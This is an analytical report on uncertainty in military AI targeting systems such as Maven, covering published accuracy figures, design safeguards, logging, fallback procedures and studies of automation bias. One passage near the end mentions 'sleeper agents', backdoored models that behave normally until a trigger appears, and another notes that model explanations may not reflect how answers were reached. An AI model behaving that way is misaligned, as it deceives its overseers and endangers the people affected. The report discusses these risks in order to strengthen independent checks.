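Testers also have to know the right answers. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at a US Army base in which software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, and soldiers confirmed the choice. Staff on a training ground can check the label by walking up to the tank. In a war, the only evidence about an object may be the video the system has already used, so a reviewer who agrees with the system's label may be making the same mistake.

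A test result applies only to the version tested. Manson says that early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, US staff had companies retrain Maven's models overnight on new satellite images because the models weren't adapted to snow or tanks. Retraining made sense, but staff who change a model overnight can't run thousands of new trials by morning, so they depend partly on monitoring the model in use to find out what changed.

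### Published accuracy figures

The Air Force result mentioned earlier came from a test of an experimental program (Tucker, 2021, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). According to Major General Daniel Simpson, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Its accuracy on the second sensor's data was "maybe about 25 percent", although its confidence was 90%. If every output had that confidence score, the ECE would be 65 percentage points.

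The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change caused the failure. Simpson blamed the training data. His figure is rough and covers a single program in 2021, so it doesn't indicate how accurate current models are. It does show that accuracy can collapse without a matching fall in confidence. Military Times repeated the figure in 2026 as accuracy in "real conditions", which makes the test sound more like combat than it was.

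Journalists most often quote a figure of about 60% for Maven. The same Military Times article states that human analysts identify objects correctly 84% of the time, while Maven does so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. It credits Pentagon data in Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg feature, the opening of which OODA Loop reprinted. The summary in the Kyiv Independent's *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* is narrower, stating that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60% and fell to 30% in snow.

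The 60% therefore seems to describe how well Maven's image recognition identified tanks in 2024 or earlier. CSIS distinguishes this image recognition from the Maven Smart System, so 60% isn't an accuracy rate for the platform's nominations. It also doesn't count false alarms. A program that finds 60 of 100 tanks might wrongly flag five farm vehicles or 500. Without that number, the comparison with soldiers doesn't show whether an army should rely on soldiers or the software. It also doesn't measure how well soldiers do with the software's help.

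Earlier figures for Maven seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One figure of about 80% for identifying people, vehicles and types of building in drone video, one week into combat trials that began in the Middle East in December 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, describes a deployment in Somalia that began by the end of 2017. Special operations troops there found the software useless at first and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

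Both figures could be true of the same detector. If it finds 80 of 100 real objects and also produces 90 false alarms, it has found 80% of the objects, but 53% of its detections are wrong. The terrain and footage also differed, so this may not be the whole explanation. Even so, comparing accuracy figures without knowing what each one counts can mislead.

One estimate from Ukraine is also low. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He expects it to work better against targets that aren't. The estimate comes from a single manufacturer, but he has little commercial reason to make the technology sound worse than it is.

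CSIS reports that Maven's performance has "improved dramatically" since exercises in 2023 and 2024, and that the system speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous. Its evidence is mostly about speed and staffing. In those exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This comparison doesn't show how many nominations were wrong. The newer models may well be much better than 60%, but outsiders can't tell how much better without a published error rate and a description of the test.

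An accurate detection can still lead to a wrongful attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, describes a US raid on the leader of Islamic State in Barisha, Syria, in 2019. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor told NPR that he and his two friends, who died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Even if he was telling the truth, the case would count as a success in a test of vehicle detection.

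Shabibi also finds no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. The title links Maven's introduction to increased harm, but a later rise would not show that Maven caused it, because US forces may have carried out more strikes or attacked different places. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven, and for Iraq and Syria even the number of such strikes is classified.

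### Uncertainty that has no number

People can measure uncertainty when they have a record of similar cases and their outcomes, but often they don't have one. The ICRC report gives the example of something that exists but isn't visible in the data. A detector that scores people visible in a courtyard would give no score for a family in the cellar.

Analysts could use past searches to estimate the chance that a house is occupied. If soldiers searched 100 houses that looked empty from the air and found people in 30 of them, the estimate for the next similar house would be 30%. But if an army bombs such houses without searching them first, it never builds that record. Aerial images taken afterwards may not show who was under the rubble, and the database may still list the houses as empty.

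Some outputs cannot be checked against an outcome. Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's language model Claude to help rank targets by strategic importance. If such a system gave a bridge an importance of 0.8, nobody could later observe whether that score was right. Testers can compare the system's ranking with one by experienced officers, but that measures only how well the system agrees with those officers, and officers disagree with each other about strategy.

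Staff can only partly test the plans that an AI system proposes. ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* describes a US exercise in which AI tools wrote 10 plans of attack in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to write three. Not all of the AI plans would have worked. Staff can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel to follow a plan, but not how the enemy would have responded to the nine plans that nobody carried out. This problem is older than AI. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that, apart from physics-based models, few models of combat have ever been adequately validated.

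People can assign a probability to anything. An analyst can say there is a 20% chance that someone is in the cellar, and a commander may find that more useful than "possibly". If the analyst makes hundreds of such estimates and later learns the outcomes, testers can measure how well calibrated they are. Until then, the 20% is an untested judgement, and another analyst may give a very different figure.

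## Design measures that reduce or contain uncertainty

Designers can restrict where a system runs and build in a check on its outputs before anyone acts on them, even though they can't quantify every uncertainty. CSET proposes judging whether a decision support system suits a task by asking about its scope, its data and how people use it.

On scope, a commander should ask whether the task is well defined and whether users understand what the system is for. That includes asking how far local conditions differ from the training data, and whether a prediction depends on physical laws or on what people will do. On data, the main question is whether the training data support the system's conclusions. On human use, the commander should treat the operators and the software as a single system and ask what they can do together. CSET also includes organisational habits under human use, because staff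 are tempted to rely too much on a tool that seems easy to use.

The questions have no pass marks, so two commanders could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether to use the system. They are probably most useful for finding a reason to stop, such as nobody knowing what the training data contain.

CSET's advice is mostly about people. It recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system, and that units qualify their operators, renew their own certification regularly, appoint an officer for responsible AI and record incidents. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, says more about design, recommending interfaces that let users challenge an output, datasets that include civilians and their movements, tests that include enemy deception, and new tests after any change to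 how the system works.

### A defined scope of use

A scope limit confines a system to the tasks, sensors, places and conditions for which testers have evidence. It addresses distribution shift and stops people from using the system for jobs it can't do.

Probasco and colleagues give the example of a tool that works out which areas a sniper at a given point could see, a task narrow enough for testers to check the answers against the terrain. They contrast this tool with early demonstrations of language models as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to an uncrewed vehicle. Operators who can ask such a system for anything in ordinary language are likely to ask for things that nobody has tested.

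Designers can build the limits of a system's testing into its software. They can program a detector tested only on vehicles not to label people, and one tested with a single sensor to reject images from any other. If a limit appears only in a manual, operators have to remember it, and they may forget when they are tired.

Limiting a system to the conditions in which it was tested means it can be used in fewer situations. If testers have tried a detector over farmland and desert in both summer and winter, an army has evidence for four combinations of terrain and season but none for cities. Staff then have to do the detector's work in a city themselves or use it there without evidence that it works.

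Scope limits also fail when conditions change inside the permitted area. Probasco and colleagues note that models of shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits, even though the models were doing the same task in the same places. Similarly, a siege can change conditions in a city while the city remains inside the permitted area.

### Warnings about unfamiliar inputs

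Software can detect some of these changes by comparing new inputs with the training data. An image classifier converts each image into a list of numbers that describe its features. The software measures how far a new image's list is from those of the training images and warns the user if the distance exceeds a threshold. Developers set the threshold based on how many false warnings they can tolerate on familiar images.

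Suppose a detector gives a warning for 80% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones. On an ordinary day, 20 of its 1,000 images are unfamiliar. The user gets 16 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so about a quarter of the warnings are correct. After heavy snow, 500 of the 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and the number of warnings rises from 65 to 425.

The jump in warnings is more informative than any single warning. A unit could decide in advance to stop using the detector if warnings pass 200 a day, so that analysts don't have to argue over each image. Even so, 100 unfamiliar images would get through without a warning on the snowy day.

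A distance measure works best when the change is visible. Probasco and colleagues describe software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If developers trained it on Houston, it may not work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks very different, and a distance measure will probably detect that difference. It is unlikely to flag a family fleeing in an ordinary car, because the image is familiar and the error is in the assumption about what the car's movements mean. It also misses good decoys, because the enemy builds them to resemble the real thing.

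### The age and origin of each record

The ICRC recommends that users be able to see how current the underlying datasets are and how much weight the system gives them. This addresses the possibility that a fact was true when recorded but is now false, which a confidence score does not reflect.

If 3% of the buildings in a city change use each year, about 26% will have changed at least once after ten years (1 − 0.97¹⁰). A target file based on a ten-year-old record should therefore look different from one based on last week's, even if the software treats them alike.

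Analysts need to know when somebody last confirmed a fact. Databases often store the date of the last edit instead, and copying an old record into a new database can make it look recent. Analysts also need to know where the information came from. Three intelligence reports that describe a house as a command post may all rely on one informant, and so amount to one piece of evidence. To show this, the software has to keep the chain of sources when it merges records, which takes work. If secrecy rules prevent an analyst from seeing the source, the screen could still show that the three reports share one.

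Designers can make target records expire, so that the software cannot nominate a building if nobody has confirmed its military use within, say, 30 days. Entries on the no-strike list should not expire this way, because a missed renewal could expose a hospital to attack. The hospital's entry should stay until someone has checked that the hospital is gone.

Expiry dates require staff to keep reconfirming records, which uses drone flights and analysts' hours. If staff have 500 records to renew by Friday, some staff may also click "confirmed" without looking, and the display will then show a recent date for a fact that nobody has checked.

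### Separate outputs for separate judgements

Designers can keep the system's judgements separate instead of merging them into one output that the user must accept or reject as a whole. The screen would show what the object is, what connects it to an armed group, where it will probably go and whom a strike might harm, each with its own evidence and uncertainty. An analyst who knows that a truck's driver is a baker can then reject the link to the armed group without disputing that the object is a truck.

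Wording can also separate evidence from prediction. Probasco and colleagues compare the statement "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases in which certain indicators appeared. The second version makes it easier to ask how many cases there were and whether the current one resembles them. If unrest followed in nine of only ten cases, the 90% is a weak basis for a forecast.

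*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, recommends that operators carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. Separate outputs make such a review possible, but it requires many staff. If a system generated 1,000 targets a day and each needed four five-minute reviews, the work would take about 333 hours a day, or roughly 42 people on eight-hour shifts. A force without enough reviewers would have to nominate fewer targets or review them less carefully.

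Too many separate figures can overwhelm the user, and the ICRC asks for interfaces that avoid this. Separate outputs can also agree and still be wrong, for example when they rely on the same inaccurate map.

### Withholding uncertain outputs

A system can also withhold its less confident outputs and send those cases to analysts. Suppose it produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and 79 of those errors are among the 300 outputs with the lowest confidence. If the system withholds those 300, the user sees 700 outputs with 21 errors, an error rate of 3% instead of 10%.

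This works only if wrong outputs tend to have lower confidence scores than right ones, as they do in the example. The scores don't have to be well calibrated. Withholding 300 outputs at random would remove about 30 errors and leave the error rate at 10%. A rule to withhold everything below 80% confidence would have done little to stop the errors of the Air Force program that was 90% confident and about 25% accurate.

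The 79 withheld errors still need to be corrected. Analysts receive 300 cases, about a quarter of them wrong, and these cases are likely to be the hardest. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. If the analysts correct 80% of the errors, about 16 remain, which brings the total to 37 in 1,000 when added to the 21 confident errors. If they have no time and approve everything, all 100 errors remain.

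| | Shown to the user | Sent to analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Errors before review | 21 | 79 | 100 |
| Errors left if analysts correct 80% | 21 | 16 | 37 |
| Errors left if analysts approve everything | 21 | 79 | 100 |

Withholding low-confidence output is safe only for some kinds of information. If the software is 40% confident that a truck is a rocket launcher, hiding the label may protect the driver, but if it is 40% confident that there are children in the courtyard, hiding that could get them killed. Designers need to set a much lower confidence threshold for displaying signs of civilians than for displaying signs of a target. The screen should also mark wherever the software has withheld something, because the user may otherwise assume that a blank area is empty.

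### Independent checks

An independent check uses different data, models and records from the output it tests. Suppose three checks each catch 80% of wrong target nominations. If they fail independently, 0.8% of wrong nominations get past all three (0.2³). If all three rely on the same wrong record, they may all approve the same wrong target, and the 0.8% figure no longer applies.

Most real sets of checks probably fall between these cases. Suppose 10 of the 100 errors come from a record that all three checks use, and none of the checks can detect those 10. The other 90 errors are independent, and 0.8% of them get through. About 10.7 errors then survive in total, 13 times as many as the simple calculation gives. Adding a fourth check that uses the same record would reduce the total only to about 10.1. If one of the three existing checks instead used a different source and caught 80% of the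 10 shared errors, the total would fall to about 2.7.

An army that wants fewer errors may gain more from a new source of data than from another reviewer. Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, recommend that users have the means and time to compare an output with data from another source. For a building, that source could be a recent photograph from the ground or a phone call to an aid organisation that works in the town. A second map or language model may not help, since mapmakers copy from each other and both models may have learned from much the same text.

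Reviewers can also lose their independence if they see the system's label first. An analyst who reads "rocket launcher, 92%" before looking at the image will find it hard to ignore that label. Designers can hide it until the analyst has entered their own, which takes longer but gives the unit two independent labels to compare.

A second source may not exist, or may arrive too late. If the system's output came from the only camera over the town, nobody can independently check what the footage shows. A form that lists three completed checks should then record that all three relied on that camera, so that the commander knows how little they add to the original output.

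### Logs and software updates

Logging helps people find out afterwards how often the system was wrong and why, but it does little for the person deciding about today's target. A useful log records the inputs, the software version, the settings, what the screen showed and what the user did. Probasco and colleagues recommend routinely keeping data on how units use a system and how well it works, and sharing performance figures with data scientists and testing specialists.

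A log that records decisions but not outcomes can be misleading. If analysts reject 10% of nominations in March and 1% in April, the software may have improved, or the analysts may have stopped checking the nominations. Only later evidence about the targets can show which happened, and that evidence may be hard to obtain after a strike.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want logs to include, in readable form, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. They also suggest that suppliers declare any limits on how well a model can be interpreted. Written reasoning can help an investigator, but Probasco and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations matched what users expected and did not reflect how the models had reached their answers. It is safer to also log the documents the software retrieved, because an investigator can check whether they support the conclusion.

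Test results apply only to the version tested, so someone has to control when a system changes. The ICRC recommends re-testing when a system's intended use changes, when a modification alters its function or effects, and when reviews of actual use show disappointing results. It also wants developers to record the limits of their tests for users, including whether a system has been tested only in simulation. Systems that continue to learn during use can change before testers finish testing them. Zhou and Greipl add that armed forces may need to restrict such systems because they are particularly unpredictable.

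An update can reduce a system's total errors while adding more serious ones. Suppose a new version corrects 60 of the old one's errors on a test set but makes 40 new ones. It makes 20 fewer errors overall, but if most of the new ones involve ambulances, the update may do more harm than good. Developers can check for this by running both versions on the same cases and examining every case where the outputs differ. They can also run the new version in the background for a while, without showing its outputs to users, and keep the old one ready in case they need to switch back. Changes to settings, such as the threshold for classifying someone as a fighter, need the same checks because they can alter the outputs as much as new software does.

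The ICRC points out that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting starts, so a model may perform worse with every week that an update is delayed. For an urgent update, such as Maven's overnight retraining for snow, a reasonable compromise is to release the model first for a narrower task, such as suggesting where an analyst should look, and to let it nominate targets only after the tests.

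Some faults may survive any test. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally until a trigger appears in use. Researchers have built such models in laboratories. Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find it, which is another reason to keep a check that doesn't use the model.

### A tested fallback procedure

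A fallback procedure sets out what staff do when the system breaks down, gives too many warnings or withholds an output. They might return to an earlier version, use a simpler tool, do the work by hand or call off the attack. Without a procedure, people improvise under pressure. At Kunduz, the attack went ahead although the emailed no-strike data never arrived. A rule that the crew may not fire until it confirms receipt would have given the crew a reason to stop.

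Manual work is a limited fallback. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to a system's recommendations may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. There may also be too few people. Emelia Probasco's 2024 CSET report on Maven describes about 20 people matching a targeting cell that once had more than 2,000 staff. If the software fails, those 20 can't do the work of 2,000, however skilled they are. A realistic fallback plan therefore has to include a lower number of targets, which commanders have to accept before they need to use the plan.

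Units can test the procedure by switching the system off without notice during an exercise and measuring how many cases staff can handle and how many they get wrong. Although this takes time away from other training, it shows whether the unit can do without the system, which matters because Probasco and colleagues want every deployment to be reversible. Calling off the attack is usually the simplest fallback, but an air defence crew facing an incoming missile may not have that choice.

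### False assurance and lost speed

Added safeguards can make people less careful. Suppose analysts used to review all 1,000 outputs in the withholding example and caught half of the 100 errors, so 50 got through. Once the system starts withholding outputs, they review only the 300 it withholds and trust the rest. If they still catch half of the errors they see, about 40 of the 79 errors in the withheld outputs get through, along with all 21 in the rest. That makes about 61 errors, up from 50.

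But the analysts have more than three times as long for each case, so they should catch more than half of the errors. Once they catch about 63% of the errors in the withheld cases, the total drops below 50. The unit can measure this by having analysts review a random sample of the 700 outputs too, which would also show how many confident errors there are. If an army adds withholding and then cuts the number of analysts, those who remain have less time for each case, so the benefit is lost but the false assurance remains.

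Organisations do cut human checks on AI targeting. Probasco and colleagues cite reporting that Israeli forces used Lavender and Gospel with extensive oversight before October 2023, and that this policy then changed. One source said, "We didn't go through them one by one". The reporting relies on anonymous sources, but it illustrates how a safeguard that depends on policy can disappear when commanders want more targets.

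The other complaint, which has some merit, is that armies buy these systems for speed and checks slow them down. Probasco and colleagues mention a rule associated with the US general Colin Powell, that a commander should decide with between 40% and 70% of the information, because waiting for more information often means deciding too late. For example, a truck carrying a rocket launcher may be gone before a second drone arrives.

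Much of the extra work, however, happens before the attack. Testers can set the scope, try out updates and rehearse the fallback without delaying any particular decision, and showing the date of a record adds no delay. Independent checks and withheld cases do take time at the moment of decision, but often less than the software has saved. The ICRC report cites an experiment in which one planning tool cut the time to develop a plan from 16 hours to 20 minutes. With two hours of checking added, the process would still be almost seven times as fast as before.

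Saving time is a poor reason to omit a check in planned attacks on buildings, but a better one when the target is moving or about to fire. Even then, Probasco and colleagues argue that the speed and number of decisions should depend on the risk and on the quality of the decision process. The ICRC notes that armed forces already recognise deliberate waiting, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

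## What users can take into account under operational conditions

Most safeguards end with a person looking at information such as a warning, a date or a second image. That person can account for the uncertainty only if they know how the output can fail, recognise when the conditions for failure are present, have the means and time to check, and are free to reject the output.

Suppose a detector labels a truck "rocket launcher, 92%", and its testers found that it confuses launchers with trucks carrying pipes. To take this fault into account, the analyst first has to know about it. They also have to suspect it in this case, which is hard if the screen shows the label without the image. To check, they need another image or a contact near the road, and time to wait for an answer. Their commander also has to accept the analyst's decision to reject the label. If one of these four conditions is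 missing, the other three may be of little use.

How freely users can reject a system's advice depends largely on their unit. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and the criteria for evaluating staff determine whether people treat judgement as an obligation or as friction. An officer whose superiors count approved targets has a reason not to check them too closely. Experiments on AI advice rarely capture this, because participants can usually reject the advice without consequences for their careers.

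### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, or under-trust, which means rejecting a machine's output despite good reason to accept it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) studied both tendencies in about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

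Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated probability of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI encourages over-reliance, and that people with more knowledge recognise AI's limits.

But switching isn't necessarily a mistake, because good advice can lead someone to correct a wrong answer. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help. The curve is therefore clearer evidence of who listens to AI advice than of who relies on it too much. The participants were also members of the public, so the experiment can't show how trained military analysts would behave.

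*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were at most 25 years old and had attended university. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer from the image, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%. The trials counted include those in which the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the survey group.

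The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. This is a sensible way to treat advice, although training may not be the reason for it. The cadets took part three years after the public, when AI tools were much more common, and they were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice questions right against 52% for the public. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but they acknowledge that they can't prove what caused it. The cadets are also students, and the experiment didn't test whether they would notice something the software had missed.

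Kahn and colleagues report much more under-trust than over-trust, with both groups rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure looks too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or about 520 trials in all. If the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong, it should have contradicted the cadet's first answer in about 260 of these trials. The researchers write that they kept only the trials with contradictions, but they report 516. They therefore seem to have counted cadets as rejecting correct advice when the cadets were right from the start and the AI agreed with them.

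*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a general study of AI advice, provides clearer evidence of under-trust. Participants were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8% of the time, so they would probably have done much better by accepting every answer. Those who were more confident beforehand were less likely to adopt an AI answer that contradicted their own. The sample was small (about 27 people, judging by the reported statistics: 37.98 / (0.70 × 2)), and the result doesn't show how soldiers would treat a targeting system.

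The right level of trust in a system depends on its accuracy. If only 15% of a detector's flags are correct, an analyst who rejects most of them isn't trusting it too little. With an accurate system, the danger is that people stop checking its output. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

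A more accurate system can be the better choice even if users catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an old system is wrong in 10% of cases and users catch half of its errors, so errors get through in 5% of cases. A new system is wrong in 2% of cases, but users have come to trust it and catch only a fifth of its errors, so errors get through in 1.6% of cases. That is a large improvement, but an army that expected users to keep catching half of the errors would have predicted 1%.

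### Officers' attitudes and decisions to strike

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey experiment carried out with experienced officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The experiment used a conjoint design, varying several features of a hypothetical system at once to work out which of them affected the officers' answers. The officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when its purpose was non-lethal, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight.

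These results count against the idea that officers simply defer to machines, but they concern attitudes to hypothetical systems. A system with every feature the officers wanted could still be wrong about a particular truck, and the experiment doesn't show whether the officers would notice.

In an experiment described by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though they warn against relying on a single study.

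Willingness to approve a strike doesn't show whether the decision was right. The extra detail may have corrected unjustified distrust of software, or it may have made people more comfortable with weak evidence. To find out which happened, researchers need cases with known right answers, including some where the system is wrong.

### Uncertainty on the screen

*Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (Riveiro et al., 2014) tested a display for air defence, where operators have a few minutes to identify an object from uncertain sensor data. Line thickness showed the accuracy of a sensor reading, a semi-transparent circle showed where the object might be, and a number between 0 and 1 gave the quality of its track. Twenty-two experienced air traffic operators identified and prioritised targets, one group with this information and one without.

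The group that saw the uncertainty needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification and took no longer to classify objects. It also labelled more objects hostile or suspect and gave them higher priority. However, the researchers found no significant difference in correct identifications, missed threats, false alarms or the operators' confidence. They suggest that experts may assume the worst when safety is at stake.

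The experiment had only about 11 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a real improvement or harm. It also can't show how a crew would behave under fire. But it gives a reason to doubt that showing uncertainty always makes people more careful about using force. A ship's crew may think it cautious to treat an aircraft they can't clearly identify as hostile, but this puts the passengers at risk if the aircraft is an airliner.

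Other studies don't show a simple benefit from displaying uncertainty either. *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* reports that neither time pressure nor uncertainty affected accuracy in a map-based helicopter landing task in mountainous terrain. A review by Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, found that static symbols generally worked better than animation. In one target identification task, people did worse when a symbol for uncertainty came with a written confidence level than when it appeared alone, perhaps because there was too much to read.

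A display of uncertainty is most likely to help when it changes what the user does next. If a wide uncertainty circle around a truck leads an analyst to request another image, the most uncertain cases get the most attention. If no other image is available, the analyst still has to guess, and the circle may only push the guess towards what they already fear or expect.

### When explanations help

Explanations improve judgement when they give the user something to check. Suppose a detector labels a truck "rocket launcher" and marks the part of the image that led to the label. If the analyst can see that the marked object is a bundle of pipes, they can catch the error. A sentence such as "classified as a launcher because of its shape and location" may sound convincing, but the analyst cannot use it to find the mistake.

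In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, participants saw the AI's answer first and an explanation afterwards. Their confidence rose, but their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. The explanations evidently didn't help them tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which both overly simple and mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. It also found that the most effective designs made users engage critically with an output and verify it independently.

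A system's confidence score can also affect how confident users are in their own judgements. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), a study of how an AI's confidence affects its users, cites earlier research in which group members' confidence moved towards that of their peers and stayed there when they later decided alone. If people respond to software in the same way, an analyst who sees scores of 95% all day may become more confident in their own judgements without becoming more accurate.

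An analyst can still use a low score to decide which truck to check first, but the score doesn't show what to look for. An explanation can, although detailed ones take time to read and shorter ones leave things out. The ICRC report notes that developers have struggled to make explanations understandable without oversimplifying them.

### Iran Air Flight 655

A crew can make a fatal mistake even when its data are correct. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes had correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner before the ship shot it down in 1988. They treat this as a case of under-trust because the crew, under extreme stress, rejected a correct output and relied on its own wrong judgement.

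Distrust doesn't fully explain the crew's error, because the ICRC report also names the confusing interface as a contributing cause. Someone can misread a display, or fail to find the relevant information on it, without deciding to distrust the system. The two failures look the same from outside, because in both the system has the right answer and the crew acts on a wrong one.

A crew that distrusts a correct identification needs evidence that the system is reliable, whereas a crew that overlooks it needs a display that shows it where the person deciding whether to fire will see it. Stress makes both failures more likely, since a crew that expects an attack may notice whatever seems to confirm one.

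Telling crews to trust the system more would be dangerous, because errors in an automated aid contributed to the deaths in the Patriot incidents of 2003. Showing uncertainty on the display might not have saved the airliner, because operators in Riveiro's experiment were more inclined to label objects hostile when they saw how uncertain the data were. A prominent warning that the aircraft's transponder signal was civilian would probably have been more useful, because it would have given the crew a specific reason to stop.

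### Minutes per nomination

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote the US admiral Brad Cooper as writing that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but that AI can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds. How much time remains for those final decisions depends on the number of nominations and the number of people who review them:

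minutes per review = (reviewers × minutes each works) / (nominations × reviews per nomination)

If 20 people, the size of the Maven team in US exercises, each spent eight hours a day only on reviews, they would have a total of 9,600 minutes a day for them. A single commander who spent 12 hours a day on approvals would have 720 minutes.

| Nominations a day | 20 reviewers, one review each | 20 reviewers, two reviews each | One commander approving all |
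|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 minutes | 48 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1,000 | 9.6 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 5,000 | 1.9 minutes | 58 seconds | 9 seconds |

The two larger volumes match the number of targets that Maven could reportedly process in a day before and after it included language models. Commanders may not have to approve every target a system processes, so these times aren't estimates of how long US officers take. They show that a unit can have several minutes for each review while the person who approves the attack has only seconds. Commanders can share approvals among more people, but each person needs the authority and knowledge to reject a target.

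At 5,000 nominations a day, the lone commander would have about as long for each as participants had to identify an aircraft in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. Participants were about 3 percentage points more likely to switch their answers in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them both less time and a more obscured image, so the result doesn't show how much of the increase came from the time limit.

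Reviewers also have less time per nomination during busy periods than the averages suggest. If half of 1,000 nominations arrive within two hours, the 20 reviewers have 4.8 minutes for each. Zhou and Greipl warn that over-reliance is particularly acute under pressure, when people have little time to cross-check an output. An officer may then approve an attack because the system proposed it, without assessing whether it is lawful. Lavender's reviewers were reportedly under such pressure, with only seconds per case, although Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably incorrect.

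If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the 20 reviewers can check 640 of 1,000 nominations a day. If the unit refuses to attack unchecked targets, faster software won't raise that limit unless it speeds up the checks.

Reviewers could instead spend 3 minutes on each of 800 apparently simple cases and 36 minutes on each of the other 200, which also takes 9,600 minutes. This is a better use of their time if someone can tell which cases are simple. If the software sorts the cases, one that it gets wrong with high confidence will probably get the 3-minute review.

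### What training can teach

Training can help with the first two conditions, knowing how an output can fail and recognising when it might. According to Kahn and colleagues, by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for such training, partly to reduce automation bias. Their results for the cadets are encouraging but don't show that training was the cause.

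Trainers can also give analysts more practice at spotting system errors than they get in normal work. An analyst who reviews 50 nominations a day from a system with a 1% error rate sees a wrong one about every two days, and may never learn which one it was. In an exercise, trainers can put 10 known errors among 50 cases and show the analyst immediately afterwards which ones they missed. Trainers also need to run sessions with very few errors, because analysts who expect one case in five to be wrong will probably look harder than they would on an ordinary day.

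The argument against relying on training is that an analyst can't recognise a failure that leaves no sign on the screen. If a detector misses a child in a courtyard, the analyst sees no label to question, and the labels look the same as before when someone has lowered the threshold for identifying fighters. Holland Michel writes in the ICRC report that users face "inherent obstacles" to assessing a system's limitations, and that these grow as systems become more complex and take on tasks that are harder to define mathematically. Users may also fail to notice that they have begun to trust a system too much or too little.

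The War on the Rocks article describes how software can narrow a commander's choices before the commander sees them. This problem is related to automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. For example, software might find three ways to deal with a truck: bomb it on the road, wait until it leaves town, or stop it at a checkpoint. If the screen shows only two ways of bombing it, the commander can compare them carefully without learning that the software also found the option of waiting.

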